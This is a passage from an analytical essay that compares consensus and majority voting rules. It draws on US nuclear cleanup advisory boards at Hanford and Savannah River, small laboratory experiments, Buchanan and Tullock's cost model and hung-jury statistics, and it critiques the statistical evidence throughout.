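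*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes experiments in which pairs of people gained from making perceptual judgments together if they were about equally good at the task, and lost if they were not. On questions of taste or interest, members also have a reason to exaggerate how much they care, since the library user who claims to care most would get the most weight. Recording members' confidence without weighting their votes partly avoids that incentive and still lets readers see whether a 5 to 4 vote reflects deep conviction or general uncertainty.

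None of these remedies can restore a fact that never came up in the discussion. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two pieces of incriminating evidence, and each also knows a different piece of exonerating evidence. Each therefore has more reason to convict than to acquit, so all three vote guilty with some confidence, and weighting the votes by confidence doesn't change the verdict. Together they hold three reasons to acquit and only two to convict, but nobody would write a minority report because nobody disagrees with the verdict.

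## Field evidence from US nuclear cleanup boards

Most laboratory groups meet briefly and make decisions that affect no one else. The US Department of Energy's citizen boards, by contrast, have advised on nuclear waste since the 1990s, some by consensus and others by majority vote. Comparing the two kinds of board led Lawless to argue for majority rule.

### How the boards came to use different rules

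In the 1980s the public learned how badly the Department of Energy had contaminated its weapons sites, and trust in it collapsed. The Keystone Center, a non-profit that manages environmental conflicts, brought together federal agencies, tribes and local citizens, who recommended setting up advisory boards. The first was the Hanford board, in 1994.

The department recommended consensus but left the choice to the boards. In *DOE's Policy of Consensus Seeking Versus Truth Seeking in Traditional American Democracy*, Lawless (2004) counted seven consensus boards and four majority boards. For 2005, Lawless and Whitton counted four consensus boards and five majority boards. The number of majority boards rose even though the total fell from 11 to nine, so either a new board had opened, at least one board had changed its rule, or the two counts had classified a board differently.

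The boards chose their own decision rules, so what Lawless and Whitton call a "natural field experiment" lacks the random assignment that would make boards with different rules otherwise alike on average. Members from organisations that distrust one another may insist on consensus because none of them wants to be outvoted. If such a board then argues more and decides more slowly, the distrust may have caused both the rule and the delay.

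### Thirteen proposals on waste shipments

The broadest comparison concerns transuranic waste, which is material such as tools, clothing and soil contaminated with plutonium or other elements heavier than uranium. Since 1999 the department has shipped this waste to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository near Carlsbad, New Mexico.

In 2003 the department asked all nine boards to support 13 recommendations for speeding up the shipments. *Stakeholder decision-making for radioactive waste management advice* (Lawless, Whitton and colleagues, 2008) reports that four of the five majority boards agreed and three of the four consensus boards refused. On average, the majority boards took about a quarter as long to decide as the consensus boards.

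Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce such a split. Suppose the fourth consensus board agreed:

| Rule | Agreed | Did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 4 | 1 |
| Consensus | 1 | 3 |

Five of the nine boards agreed. If the decision rule made no difference, each of the 126 possible sets of five boards would be equally likely to be the ones that agreed. Twenty of these sets contain four majority boards and one consensus board, and one contains all five majority boards. The chance of a split at least this favourable to majority rule is therefore 21/126, or about 0.17.

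That probability is one-sided. A two-sided test also counts splits in the other direction that are no more likely than the actual one. There are five such splits, each with all four consensus boards and one majority board agreeing, and they raise the probability to 26/126, or about 0.21. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if this probability is below 0.05. If the fourth consensus board had also refused, the two-sided probability would have been 6/126, or about 0.048, so a different decision by one board would have made the result significant.

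The difference in speed also rests on only a few boards. If every majority board took one month, three consensus boards took two and the fourth took ten, the consensus boards would average four months, though most took only two. Meeting schedules also affect how long decisions take. The Hanford board met in February and April 2003, so postponing a decision to the next meeting would have added two months.

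It is also unclear where the proposals came from. Lawless and colleagues attribute them to the department's scientists. But *Recommendation to Accelerate Removal of Remote-Handled Transuranic Waste* (2003), a letter from the Oak Ridge Site Specific Advisory Board in Tennessee, describes what is apparently the same set. According to the letter, a workshop of the boards in Carlsbad approved the recommendations, which covered concerns the sites shared. More than 100 people took part, according to the Northern New Mexico board's minutes (NNMCAB, 2003). In the minutes of a Savannah River committee (SRS CAB, 2003), the chair of the discussion also refers to recommendations "written in Carlsbad" at the boards' meetings. If these were the 13 proposals, the majority boards were endorsing ideas that board members had helped to shape, rather than outside expert advice.

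The boards also had different interests. Oak Ridge held about 90 per cent of the radioactivity in the department's "remote-handled" transuranic waste, which is too radioactive for workers to handle directly, and wanted the waste removed. Together, the sites at the workshop expected to have 226,521 cubic metres of transuranic waste, 29 per cent more than the repository could legally take, although the Oak Ridge board thought some estimates might be too high.

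Hanford had another concern, because the department was sending it transuranic waste from other sites. In April 2003, Washington State was suing to stop these imports until the department agreed to cleanup deadlines, according to the Hanford Advisory Board's *Final Meeting Summary* (2003). If Hanford's board was one of the three that refused, its members may have shared the state's objection.

Consensus boards do not always oppose shipments. In 2020 the chairs of the local boards drafted a joint recommendation that praised the transport programme. According to EM SSAB (2022), the body to which the local boards belong, seven of the eight approved it and only Nevada's did not, so the Hanford board must have been among them.

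### Savannah River against Hanford

Lawless and colleagues focus on the Hanford and Savannah River boards, whose sites have the largest cleanup budgets. Both boards had to decide how to respond to waste from a laboratory in Columbus, Ohio, and their responses provide the closest thing to a direct comparison.

In February 2003 the Hanford board expressed "grave concern" about shipments of this waste to Hanford. It asked Washington State, in *Acceptance of Offsite TRU Waste* (Hanford Advisory Board, 2003), to make the department document everything it planned to send, and it wanted the public to have full access to the information. In 2005 the Savannah River board recommended taking Columbus waste that was bound for Hanford, and in the process obtained the department's promises to ship the site's large containers of transuranic waste by 2007 and remove all its remote-handled transuranic waste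 by 2009. The board had proposed a similar bargain in 2000, when it agreed to accept waste from another Ohio site if the department took away more than it brought in, preferably twice as much.

This is good evidence that the Savannah River board gave practical advice, because its conditions were specific and anyone could check whether the department had met them. But Hanford's request for documents was practical too, and the two boards differed mainly in what they wanted. The Savannah River board could also be more confident that imported waste would leave again, because its site had shipped 2,500 drums of transuranic waste by March 2003, compared with Hanford's 551.

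The other main comparison concerns high-level waste, the intensely radioactive material left over from extracting plutonium. Both sites store it in underground tanks. The department plans to turn it into glass, a process called vitrification, and then close the tanks. Savannah River closes its tanks by filling them with a cement-like grout.

The first row of this table comes from Lawless and Whitton, and the rest from Lawless in 2019.

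| | Hanford (consensus) | Savannah River (majority) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations on high-level waste, 1994–2005 | 14 | 29 |
| High-level waste tanks closed by 2019 | 0 | 8 |
| Canisters of high-level waste glass by 2019 | 0 | 4,200 |
| Transuranic waste still to ship in 2019 | 11,000 drums | 750 cubic metres |

The recommendation counts may not be comparable. The Hanford board sends its advice in letters, and Sager and Zakaras found that one letter could contain more than 20 recommendations. If Lawless and Whitton counted letters, 14 understates the board's advice. The transuranic waste figures use different units, but 11,000 standard drums hold about 2,300 cubic metres, roughly three times as much as remained at Savannah River.

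Savannah River was clearly further ahead, but its board deserves credit only if its advice changed what the site did. The glass canisters are weak evidence of that, because the site started making glass in 1996, only two years after the department created its first board. The plant must have been largely built before the board could give any advice about it.

The closure of tanks 18 and 19 is better evidence. The department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had exchanged plans and questions for almost seven years without closing either tank. At a public board meeting in November 2011, South Carolina's regulators complained that the department was about to miss its legal deadline for tank 19. After a strenuous debate, the board recommended closing both tanks immediately. The agencies soon agreed, and one senior official said headquarters had acted faster than at any other time in the official's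 many years of service. The board's intervention probably helped, but so did the deadline and the regulators' public complaint. The same recommendation from a consensus board might have had as much influence.

Lawless and Whitton also credit the Savannah River board with prompting a change in the law. In 2003 a federal judge effectively stopped the department's programme for closing tanks. The board urged the department to seek new legislation, and Congress passed a law that let Savannah River resume closures but excluded Hanford. Lawless and Whitton suggest that Hanford may have been excluded partly because its board took no position. Washington State's position probably mattered more, since the state regulated the site and was already in court against the department.

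### The letter that Oregon blocked

In 2005, Oregon refused to let the Hanford board sign the chairs' joint letter, which offered "some support" for opening the planned Yucca Mountain repository and asked for a national policy on transuranic waste buried before 1970. Oregon objected to the wording about the repository's standards. This is not a clear example of one member overruling the rest, because several other members had concerns too. Hanford's chair said that some of them might have blocked the letter even if Oregon had not.

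The Savannah River board narrowly approved the letter by majority vote, while Hanford's consensus rule kept its board from signing. The losing side at Savannah River filed a minority report, drafted by Lawless, that objected to the letter's weak support for Yucca Mountain and its request for a national policy. The department then kept its policy of deciding site by site what to do with the buried waste, as the minority wanted.

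### Civility and unanimous decisions

Lawless quotes an earlier evaluation that found a "lack of civility" at the Hanford board, including personal attacks that the board had not managed to control. At Savannah River, the same evaluators found pride in the board, "camaraderie, and sense of family". Lawless counts this contrast in favour of majority rule, although he thinks the difference in mood came from the boards' different achievements.

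These observations fit poorly with the claim that consensus-seeking promotes groupthink, since groupthink suppresses open conflict and these members attacked each other in meetings. At Savannah River, which had a majority-rule board, members told interviewers that they disliked the dominant voices on the board but, according to Lawless and colleagues, never complained in public. Lawless and colleagues conclude that the complaints did not affect the board's decisions, but the complaints also show that members of a majority-rule board withheld criticism from public discussion.

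The boards' membership may explain more of the contrast than their rules do. Savannah River's board had more minority members than Hanford's (40 per cent compared with 9) and more women (48 per cent compared with 28). But Hanford reserved seats for organisations with opposing interests, from anti-nuclear groups to labour unions, so close relations among its members were unlikely. *Is the Department of Energy trying to smother Hanford critique?*, a 2012 Crosscut news article, even credits the need for unanimity with turning long-time foes into allies on most cleanup issues.

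Lawless and Whitton claim that the two boards reached unanimous decisions about equally often, but they give no figures. Hanford's formal advice is almost always unanimous, at least in the board's broad sense of consensus. If the claim is right, nearly all of Savannah River's decisions must also have been unanimous, and its members seldom used their power to outvote a minority.

Majority rule could still have affected those decisions. Members who expect to lose a vote may give way sooner, and a board that can vote may take on subjects a consensus board avoids. To find out, researchers would have to follow proposals from first draft to final decision, including any the boards dropped.

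### What else differed between the sites

Hanford had a harder cleanup job than Savannah River. Lawless and Whitton report that its 149 single-wall and 28 double-wall tanks had more problems and significantly more leakage than Savannah River's. It also had 75,800 cubic metres of transuranic waste buried before 1970, compared with 4,500 at Savannah River. Hanford was still building its glass-making plant when Savannah River's was already operating, and in 2005 the department halted construction of the part for high-level waste until at least the following year.

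The sites also faced different legal disputes. Besides suing over waste imports, Washington State took the department to court over its slow progress on the tanks. In 2010 Lawless and colleagues reported that the settlement would delay Hanford's 2018 target for closing the tanks, but they gave the new date as 2040 in one passage and 2048 in another. They blamed the Hanford board for letting relations between the department and its regulators deteriorate. But the state had its own legal powers and reasons to sue, and the board could not have stopped it.

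Savannah River also had long delays. It closed its first two tanks in 1997. When it began work on closing another in 2000, opponents sued and the closures stopped. The new law allowed them to resume, but it also gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a role, which led to the long delay over tanks 18 and 19. The site went about 14 years without closing a tank, although its board voted by majority throughout. Other factors could easily outweigh any contribution from majority rule.

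A cleanup site can also save time without its board's encouragement. Normally, the department and its regulators have to approve a separate cleanup plan for each contaminated area. Under a simpler procedure, one approved plan can cover several similar areas. The Savannah River board championed this procedure and helped speed up the cleanup of eight basins that had held radioactive water. But Hanford had used the procedure first, and its board had not promoted it.

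The boards only give advice, so their recommendations compete with decisions by Congress, the courts, state regulators and the department itself. A fair comparison would have to allow for these decisions. Lawless recognised this in 2004, called for independent reviews and said that future comparisons should "control for site and operational differences". The 2006 and 2019 comparisons of the two sites do not include such controls.

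Independent reviews would have been especially useful because Lawless was a founding member of the Savannah River board and still belonged to it in 2004. He knew its work in detail, but he also had a stake in showing that the board had done well. The most useful evidence might come from a board that changed its decision rule while its site and most of its members stayed the same.

### Is a good board one that agrees?

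Lawless and colleagues often treat support for the department's plans as a sign of good judgment. In the 2003 comparison, for instance, the majority-rule boards do well because they supported the proposals. This makes sense only if the proposals were good, and the department's record shows why that needs checking. According to Lawless, before 1985 the department disposed of 95 per cent of its solid military radioactive waste in cardboard boxes in open pits. A board that agreed with the department then would have endorsed the practices that made the cleanup necessary.

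The department found the Hanford board harder to deal with. In 1998 its Hanford manager wrote that discussions about the tanks had become "increasingly contentious", and in 2003 its managers complained that special interests dominated the board. In 2012 the department proposed enforcing term limits, which members saw as an attempt to remove its critics. The chair suspected that the department wanted "cheerleaders", and another member told a local newspaper that most of the other boards were "rubber stamp boards". A department official told Crosscut that the department was only bringing the board into line with federal rules. This friction may mean the board was obstructive, or that it was doing its job as a watchdog.

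The Savannah River board was also willing to challenge the department. In March 2000 the department unexpectedly shut down an incinerator it had been using to treat old radioactive solvent. The board asked the department to resume using the incinerator until it had an alternative. But the incinerator cost about $20 million a year to run and lacked the shielding to burn the most radioactive part of the solvent, so it had treated only the watery part.

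The board then set up a group that worked with the department and the state to find a better solution. The department finished treating the watery part in 2004, 15 years before the legal deadline, but the more radioactive part was still waiting for treatment in early 2008. The board's quick first response would have kept an expensive and inadequate plant running, whereas the slower work that followed produced a faster and cheaper solution for at least some of the waste.

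The boards' advice can also be compared with what independent experts recommended. The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government on science, and the Savannah River board both doubted that digging up old transuranic waste would reduce the risk much. But the academy favoured national standards for such waste, and the board opposed them. The academy also recommended postponing the closure of some Savannah River tanks, while the board refused to wait for new technology. The board may have been right about the drawbacks of delay, but its disagreements with the academy make it harder to claim that majority rule leads boards to follow the scientific evidence.

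Another test is how the boards' advice looks in hindsight. In 2005 the board chairs asked the department to prepare contingency plans in case problems at Hanford spread to Yucca Mountain and other sites. The Savannah River board thought this would distract the department from opening the repository at Yucca Mountain. The repository never opened, so preparing for other possibilities now looks sensible.

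Lawless himself values a board's criticism of the department when he discusses a Savannah River plant that was meant to turn surplus plutonium into reactor fuel. The department did not let the board examine the project, and cancelled it in 2018, when the plant was about 70 per cent complete and far over budget. Lawless argues that the project probably failed because it lacked the board's scrutiny. Nobody can know whether the board would have saved it, but his argument assumes that a board can be useful by challenging the department, and the Hanford board should be judged by the same standard.

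### The sites in 2026

In October 2025 the department began turning Hanford's tank waste into glass. It has so far treated only low-activity waste, which makes up most of the volume but contains much less of the radioactivity. High-level waste is due to follow in the 2030s, so Hanford still has no high-level canisters to compare with Savannah River's. Savannah River has also expanded its tank waste treatment, starting up a large plant for salt waste in 2020.

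Hanford's transuranic waste has moved more slowly. Ebert (2026), a department official, reports in the presentation *Hanford TRU Program* about 11,000 containers in above-ground storage, matching the number of drums in Lawless's 2019 table. About 6,300 of them could be certified for shipment. Another 13,000 containers still had to be retrieved, and in March 2026 the department was working on the certification programme it needed to ship them to New Mexico.

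Savannah River has therefore kept its lead, but Hanford began making glass while its board still worked by consensus. In a column in Tri-Cities Business News, the Hanford board still describes itself as a "consensus board" and expects the cleanup to continue until at least the 2070s. Coleman and Burke, its chair and vice chair, said the board planned to advise the department in 2026 on several subjects, including how to ship transuranic waste.

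## Laboratory tests of speed and practicality

Laboratory researchers can give every group the same question and the same amount of time and vary only the decision rule. This removes the differences in waste, lawsuits and membership that make Hanford and Savannah River hard to compare. These experiments provide some evidence that majority rule is faster, but very little that it is more practical.

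### The 2006 pilot

Lawless and Whitton gave each group 30 minutes and compared consensus-seeking with majority rule. They predicted that members would endorse their group's decisions about equally under both rules, that majority groups would make more decisions in the time, and that outside judges would find those decisions more practical. They reported three results:

| Outcome | Result | Statistic |
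|---|---|---|
| Members' endorsement | Slightly higher under majority rule, but not significantly | t(98) = 0.35 |
| Number of decisions | Higher under majority rule | χ²(1) = 4.83, p ≈ 0.03 |
| Practicality, according to an outsider | Higher under majority rule | χ²(1) = 4.12, p ≈ 0.04 |

The 98 degrees of freedom imply 100 participants. If half of them worked under each rule, endorsement was about 0.07 standard deviations higher under majority rule, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.3 in favour of consensus to almost 0.5 in favour of majority rule. Lawless and Whitton took this as support for their prediction of no difference, but a pilot of this size could easily miss a moderate difference in either direction.

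They don't report how many decisions the groups made. If they tested the two totals against an even split, 61 decisions under majority rule and 39 under consensus would give almost the same statistic:

(61 − 39)² / (61 + 39) = 4.84

This test treats the 100 decisions as independent, like 100 tosses of a coin, but decisions by the same group involve the same people and habits. Suppose there were ten groups under each rule, and one quick majority group made 25 of the 61 decisions. The other nine would have averaged four each, compared with 3.9 for the consensus groups, so the quick group would account for nearly all of the difference. The test statistic must exceed 3.84 to be significant. The result on speed would lose significance if the variance between groups were 26 per cent higher than the test assumes, and the result on practicality would lose it at 7 per cent.

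The practicality result may not be a separate finding. Groups that make more decisions will usually make more practical ones too, even if the share of practical decisions is the same under both rules. In a test of this kind, the statistic shrinks in proportion to the totals. If the outsider had called 85 per cent of the decisions practical under each rule, one would therefore expect a statistic of about 4.12, which is 85 per cent of 4.83.

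Lawless and Whitton had planned to use a group of outside judges but report the verdict of "an outsider". They don't say what this person counted as practical, or whether the person knew which rule each group had used. Lawless was on the Savannah River board at the time, according to dates Lawless and colleagues gave in 2010, so a judge who didn't know the rule would have been especially valuable. But this was only a pilot, and the full experiment had already begun.

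### The sequels

Lawless and colleagues described the full experiment in 2008, when it was nearly finished. College students had to recommend ways to improve their college experience. Consensus groups made more comments and took longer to reach a single decision, while majority groups made more recommendations, and more practical ones. The report gave no figures. The extra comments are consistent with the longer deliberations of mock juries that had to be unanimous, but less so with the pilot's hypothesis that majority rule leads a group to process more information.

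In *Restructuring a Military Medical Department Research Center*, Lawless, Wood and Tung (2008) wrote that majority rule often leads to faster and more practical decisions. But when Lawless and colleagues reviewed their research programme in 2010, they cited the nuclear boards again and reported no laboratory results.

A later paper, *Group Decision-making: Consensus Rule Versus Majority Rule*, is less favourable to majority rule. Only a summary is available, in a reading list by Sambodhi, an Indian research consultancy. The summary names no authors, but the earlier findings it describes match those of Lawless's team. The researchers had consistently found in the laboratory that majority groups decided faster. When they tested groups of three, however, they could not replicate their findings that majority decisions were more practical and of better quality. They then ran another experiment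 with groups of three to seven, using the Wason selection task, but the summary does not give the results.

It was reasonable to try larger groups, because two opponents can have five neutrals to persuade in a group of seven but only one in a group of three. The difference between the two rules also grows from one vote to three. But without the new results, the only laboratory evidence for practicality is the pilot and an interim report without figures.

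In the Wason task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they have to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The K is irrelevant, and the 4 cannot break the rule whatever is behind it. Most people choose the A but miss the 7, and many turn over the 4. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age. They then check the beer drinker and the person who is too young, who correspond to the A and the 7.

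This makes the task a good test of quality, because a member who sees the answer can prove it to the others. Suppose one person in ten can solve it alone. A group of three then has a 27 per cent chance of including at least one solver, and a group of seven has a 52 per cent chance. Under majority rule, a lone solver in the larger group has to convince three others. Under unanimity, the solver has to convince all six but can block a wrong answer, so unanimity might be slower but more accurate. The task can't test practicality, though, because nobody has to act on the answer.

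### Problem solvers and problem finders

In May 2019, Akiyoshi, Lawless and colleagues compared the two rules in simulated workshops in Japan, reported in *Effective Decision Rules for Public Engagement in Radioactive Waste Disposal*. After a lecture by a government expert, 51 students from two universities formed five groups, three deciding by majority and two by consensus. Each group had to approve or reject an underground nuclear waste repository near the universities, assuming that the area was geologically the best candidate.

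The majority groups mentioned more place names than the consensus groups and argued both for and against the repository, while the consensus groups tended to focus on risks and accidents. Lawless described the majority participants as "problem solvers" who explored all potential solutions, and the consensus participants as "problem finders" who preferred to rule out alternatives. Neither Lawless nor the slides by Akiyoshi and colleagues explain how the two types were identified. The slides also omit the number of place names mentioned and the groups' decisions on the repository.

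Counting place names makes sense because they tie a discussion to an actual location. But anyone judging a repository has to consider accidents, and a group that finds a real problem may be more useful than one that weighs the arguments evenly.

Five groups are also too few to rule out chance. There are ten ways to choose which two of them seek consensus, so even if both consensus groups had named fewer places than every majority group, the probability of that happening by chance would be one in ten. Akiyoshi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that majority rule works across societies. They also draw on case studies from Britain and the United States and on an online survey of 3,188 people in Japan. More than 70 per cent of those surveyed wanted a referendum in the community chosen for the repository, but their support for a vote can't show how voting affects a group's discussion.

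### An urn and an interest rate

The most detailed test of speed comes from two economists with no stake in the dispute over the boards. Alan Blinder had been vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and had come away thinking that committees are slow to act. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (2000; published in a journal in 2005), Blinder and Morgan tested whether groups decide more slowly than individuals and whether a unanimity rule slows them further.

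The researchers used two tasks, each with 20 groups of five students. The students played alone and together, and every group used both rules, with half starting under majority rule. The experimenter acted once three of the five members told him to under majority rule, and once all five did under unanimity. Members could talk as much as they liked.

In the first task, a computer drew balls from an electronic urn that started with equal numbers of red and blue. At a random point within the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70 per cent of one colour. The players could guess that colour whenever they felt ready, and scored

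S = 40 + 60C − L

where C is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and L is the number of draws between the change and the guess. Guessing before the change cost points in the same way.

In the second task, the students set the interest rate in a simulated economy for 20 periods. Unemployment, U, followed the equation

Uₜ − 5 = 0.6(Uₜ₋₁ − 5) + 0.3(iₜ₋₁ − πₜ₋₁ − 5) − Gₜ + eₜ

where i is the interest rate, π is inflation and e is random noise. G, which stands for the effect of government spending and taxes, began at zero and jumped to 0.3 or −0.3 within the first ten periods. The students saw only unemployment and inflation, so they had to spot the jump through the noise. They lost points for missing targets of 5 per cent unemployment and 2 per cent inflation, and for every change in the interest rate. The delay was the number of periods between the jump and their first change.

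| Task | Measure | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn | Average delay, in draws | 6.85 | 6.34 |
| Urn | Correct guesses | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| Interest rate | Average delay, in periods | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Interest rate | Average score out of 100 | 88.0 | 88.6 |

Blinder and Morgan concluded that requiring unanimity rather than a majority made no significant difference to how long groups took to decide. Groups were about as fast as individuals, and more accurate. In the urn task, groups decided half a draw sooner under unanimity, a difference that was significant on a one-tailed test. But a one-tailed test is meant for a difference whose direction was predicted in advance, and Blinder and Morgan had predicted that unanimity would be slower.

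They also treated rounds played by the same five students as separate observations, a weakness shared by the Lawless and Whitton pilot. Groups can differ a lot by chance. In the second half of group play with the urn, the ten groups that had started under unanimity averaged 88.7 points and the other ten averaged 85.2, a gap that Blinder and Morgan could not explain and treated as a fluke. In the interest rate task, even if every round is treated as a separate observation, the figures are compatible with unanimity being anywhere from about 0.3 periods quicker to 0.8 periods slower.

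Observations of the groups may be more informative than the averages. It was hard to tell which rule a group was using, because once three or four students agreed, the others almost always went along immediately. One group agreed unanimously to decide by majority vote.

### Why the results on speed differ

Blinder and Morgan measured delay by how many balls a group drew as evidence before it guessed. They did not time the groups, so five students could argue for ten minutes about whether to draw another ball without adding to the delay. Lawless and Whitton instead counted how many decisions a group made in half an hour. Requiring unanimity could easily reduce that number without making a group draw more balls. A shorter delay also isn't always better, since Blinder and Morgan believed that their players usually guessed too soon.

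Members also had less reason to hold out in the urn task. Everyone saw the same balls and received the same score, so a dissenter had nothing to gain by blocking the others. Students recommending improvements to their college may want different things. If one wants cheaper parking and another wants longer library hours, neither has much reason to agree to the other's proposal.

The speed advantage of majority rule depends on the size of the group and on whether its members decide independently. Suppose each of the nine members of a library board comes to agree with a proposal independently, with the same chance of doing so in every minute, and takes ten minutes on average. The fifth member will agree after about 7.5 minutes and the ninth after about 28, so majority rule is almost four times as fast as unanimity. In a group of three, the second member agrees after about 8 minutes and the third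 after about 18, so majority rule is only about twice as fast. If the remaining members agree as soon as there is a majority, as Blinder and Morgan's students did, the two rules take the same time.

Saral, Puca and Sepe argue that groups talk until they fully agree when talking is free, but stop once they have the votes they need when it is costly. A 30-minute limit may similarly discourage members from waiting for the last few votes, which may be why majority groups got through more decisions in the pilot.

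### A better measure of practicality

A sound experiment would give every group the same question and ask for one recommendation, so that no group could raise its score by splitting one idea into three. Researchers could then time each decision and judge its practicality separately.

The judges would need a definition. A practical recommendation names someone who should act and a concrete step for that person to take, and it should be possible to find out later whether the step was taken. Three versions of a recommendation from a student group might score like this:

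| Recommendation | Names an actor | Names a step | Can be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The food should be better | No | No | No |
| The canteen should open for longer | No | Yes | Partly |
| The catering manager should keep the canteen open until 9 p.m. from January | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A real recommendation often combines stronger and weaker requests. Akiyoshi and colleagues reproduce one from the Savannah River board about using the site's land for pollinators. The board asks the Department of Energy to test the honey for contaminants if feasible, which is a clear step, but one the department could decline as infeasible. The board also asks the department to "consider working with local gardening clubs", which the department could do just by thinking about it. Judges should therefore score each request separately and then average the scores for each group.

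At least two people should score every recommendation without knowing which rule produced it. Someone would first have to remove vote counts and phrases such as "we all agreed". The researchers should also report how often the judges agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two judges each call 80 per cent of recommendations practical and agree on 84 per cent of them. By chance alone they would agree on 68 per cent (0.8² + 0.2²). A common measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, is then

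(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

which means that they achieved only half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The definition would probably need more work before anyone relied on their scores.

The analysis should compare groups rather than individual decisions. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, researchers would need about 63 groups under each rule. With five people in each group, that is 630 participants, more than six times as many as in the 2006 pilot.

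Finally, the researchers need to check which recommendations the college carries out. The college could agree in advance to consider them all, without knowing which rule each group had used, and the researchers could return after six months. If high-scoring recommendations were no more likely to be carried out than the rest, the judges were probably rewarding precise wording. The researchers should also ask how much each change mattered to students, because even a trivial request, such as replacing one light bulb, would get full marks for practicality.

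## Delay, deadlock and acceptance outside the laboratory

In a laboratory, a group that can't agree loses a few minutes and a little money. Elsewhere, a deadlocked jury may lead to a second trial, and a single government can delay sanctions for months. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock showed how to weigh such delays against the harm of being outvoted.

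### Two costs

Buchanan and Tullock ask which voting rule people would choose before they know what they will be voting on. Each member expects *external costs*, which they bear when the group does something they oppose, and *decision-making costs*, which are the time and effort it takes to agree. Requiring more votes lowers external costs but raises decision-making costs, so the best rule is the one with the lowest total.

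Suppose k members of the nine-member library board must agree, external costs are 10(9 − k) and decision-making costs are k². The total is

10(9 − k) + k² = 65 + (k − 5)²

which is lowest when k is 5.

| Members who must agree | External cost | Decision-making cost | Total | Total if external costs double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1 | 81 | 161 |
| 3 | 60 | 9 | 69 | 129 |
| 5 | 40 | 25 | 65 | 105 |
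| 7 | 20 | 49 | 69 | 89 |
| 9 | 0 | 81 | 81 | 81 |

If the board's decisions could hurt members twice as much, unanimity would be the best rule in the model. If they could hurt only half as much, the best rule would require just two or three votes. Majority rule therefore has no special status in the model. Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025), in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, give the example of a university department buying a pot of coffee, which does not really need the consent of half the staff.

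In large groups, k² probably understates the cost of unanimity. Because every member's consent is required, any member can hold out for a reward. In a passage that Hoffer and Niederjohn quote, Buchanan and Tullock expect these rewards to match members' "stubbornness and apparent unreasonableness" and think the cost of bargaining might approach infinity.

The model also leaves out the cost of doing nothing. In the model, external costs are zero under unanimity because anyone who would be harmed can refuse, but if one member blocks a new boiler, the other eight have to work in the cold. The political scientist Douglas Rae made this objection in the 1970s. If the expected cost of inaction rose by 4 with each extra vote required, the rule with the lowest total cost in the example would require three votes instead of five.

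### Groups that set their own rule

Hoffer and Niederjohn tested whether people choose rules as the model predicts. They put 85 participants into groups of five for nine rounds. In each round, the group first decided how many of its five votes a decision would need. A randomly chosen member then proposed a point on a grid, where every member had a different favourite spot. Members started with $30 each and lost 10 to 50 cents for every unit of distance between their favourite spot and the group's point. The proposer also had to buy the other members' votes at the group's expense. If three proposals failed or two minutes ran out, everyone earned nothing.

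The table shows how many votes participants wanted to require, on average.

| Loss per unit of distance | Votes cost $0.50 | Votes cost $1 | Votes cost $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 2.78 | 2.49 | 2.18 |
| $0.25 | 3.06 | 2.53 | 2.16 |
| $0.50 | 3.66 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

Participants wanted stricter rules when votes were cheap and a bad outcome was expensive, as Buchanan and Tullock would expect. But when votes cost $2, participants hardly reacted to the size of the loss. No group chose unanimity in any of the 153 rounds.

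Groups that required fewer votes also earned more. In all eight rounds where some groups required two votes and others three, the two-vote groups earned more on average. Part of that gap is the price of the extra vote, and the groups chose their own rules, so they may have differed in other ways. Some of the published earnings must also be wrong. In one round, groups that let one person decide are reported to have averaged $318, but five members with $30 each could have earned at most $150.

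Participants could not talk, so a dissenter could vote a proposal down but not explain what was wrong with it. The experiment shows that people respond to the drawbacks in the model, but it leaves out the main benefit that defenders of consensus-seeking claim.

### Juries that cannot agree

Hung juries are one of the easiest forms of deadlock to count. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reported that juries hung in 5.6 per cent of trials where the verdict had to be unanimous and 3.1 per cent where a majority was enough. In 2002 the National Center for State Courts found an average hung-jury rate of about 6 per cent in 30 large urban courts. About a third of the hung cases it followed went to a new jury, and most of the rest ended in a plea bargain or a dismissal.

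Kalven and Zeisel's figures suggest that requiring unanimity causes two or three extra mistrials per hundred trials, although the states that allowed majority verdicts may have differed in other ways. A hung jury isn't always a waste, because if jurors split over weak evidence, it may be right that they don't convict.

Juries in England and Wales must first try to reach a unanimous verdict, but since 1967 judges have been able to accept a verdict agreed by ten of the twelve jurors after at least two hours of deliberation. Cheryl Thomas found in 2010 that juries there failed to reach a verdict on fewer than 1 per cent of the charges they considered.

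The United States has moved the other way. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the Supreme Court held that a state needs a unanimous jury to convict anyone of a serious crime. Ten of twelve jurors had found Evangelisto Ramos guilty of murder, which was enough under Louisiana's rules at the time. Oregon was the only other state that still allowed such convictions. When the Court accepted them in 1972, several justices weighed what unanimity achieves in modern trials. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court in 2020, refused to do the same, because the right to a jury trial had included unanimity when it was adopted. The ruling therefore isn't evidence that unanimous juries reach better verdicts.

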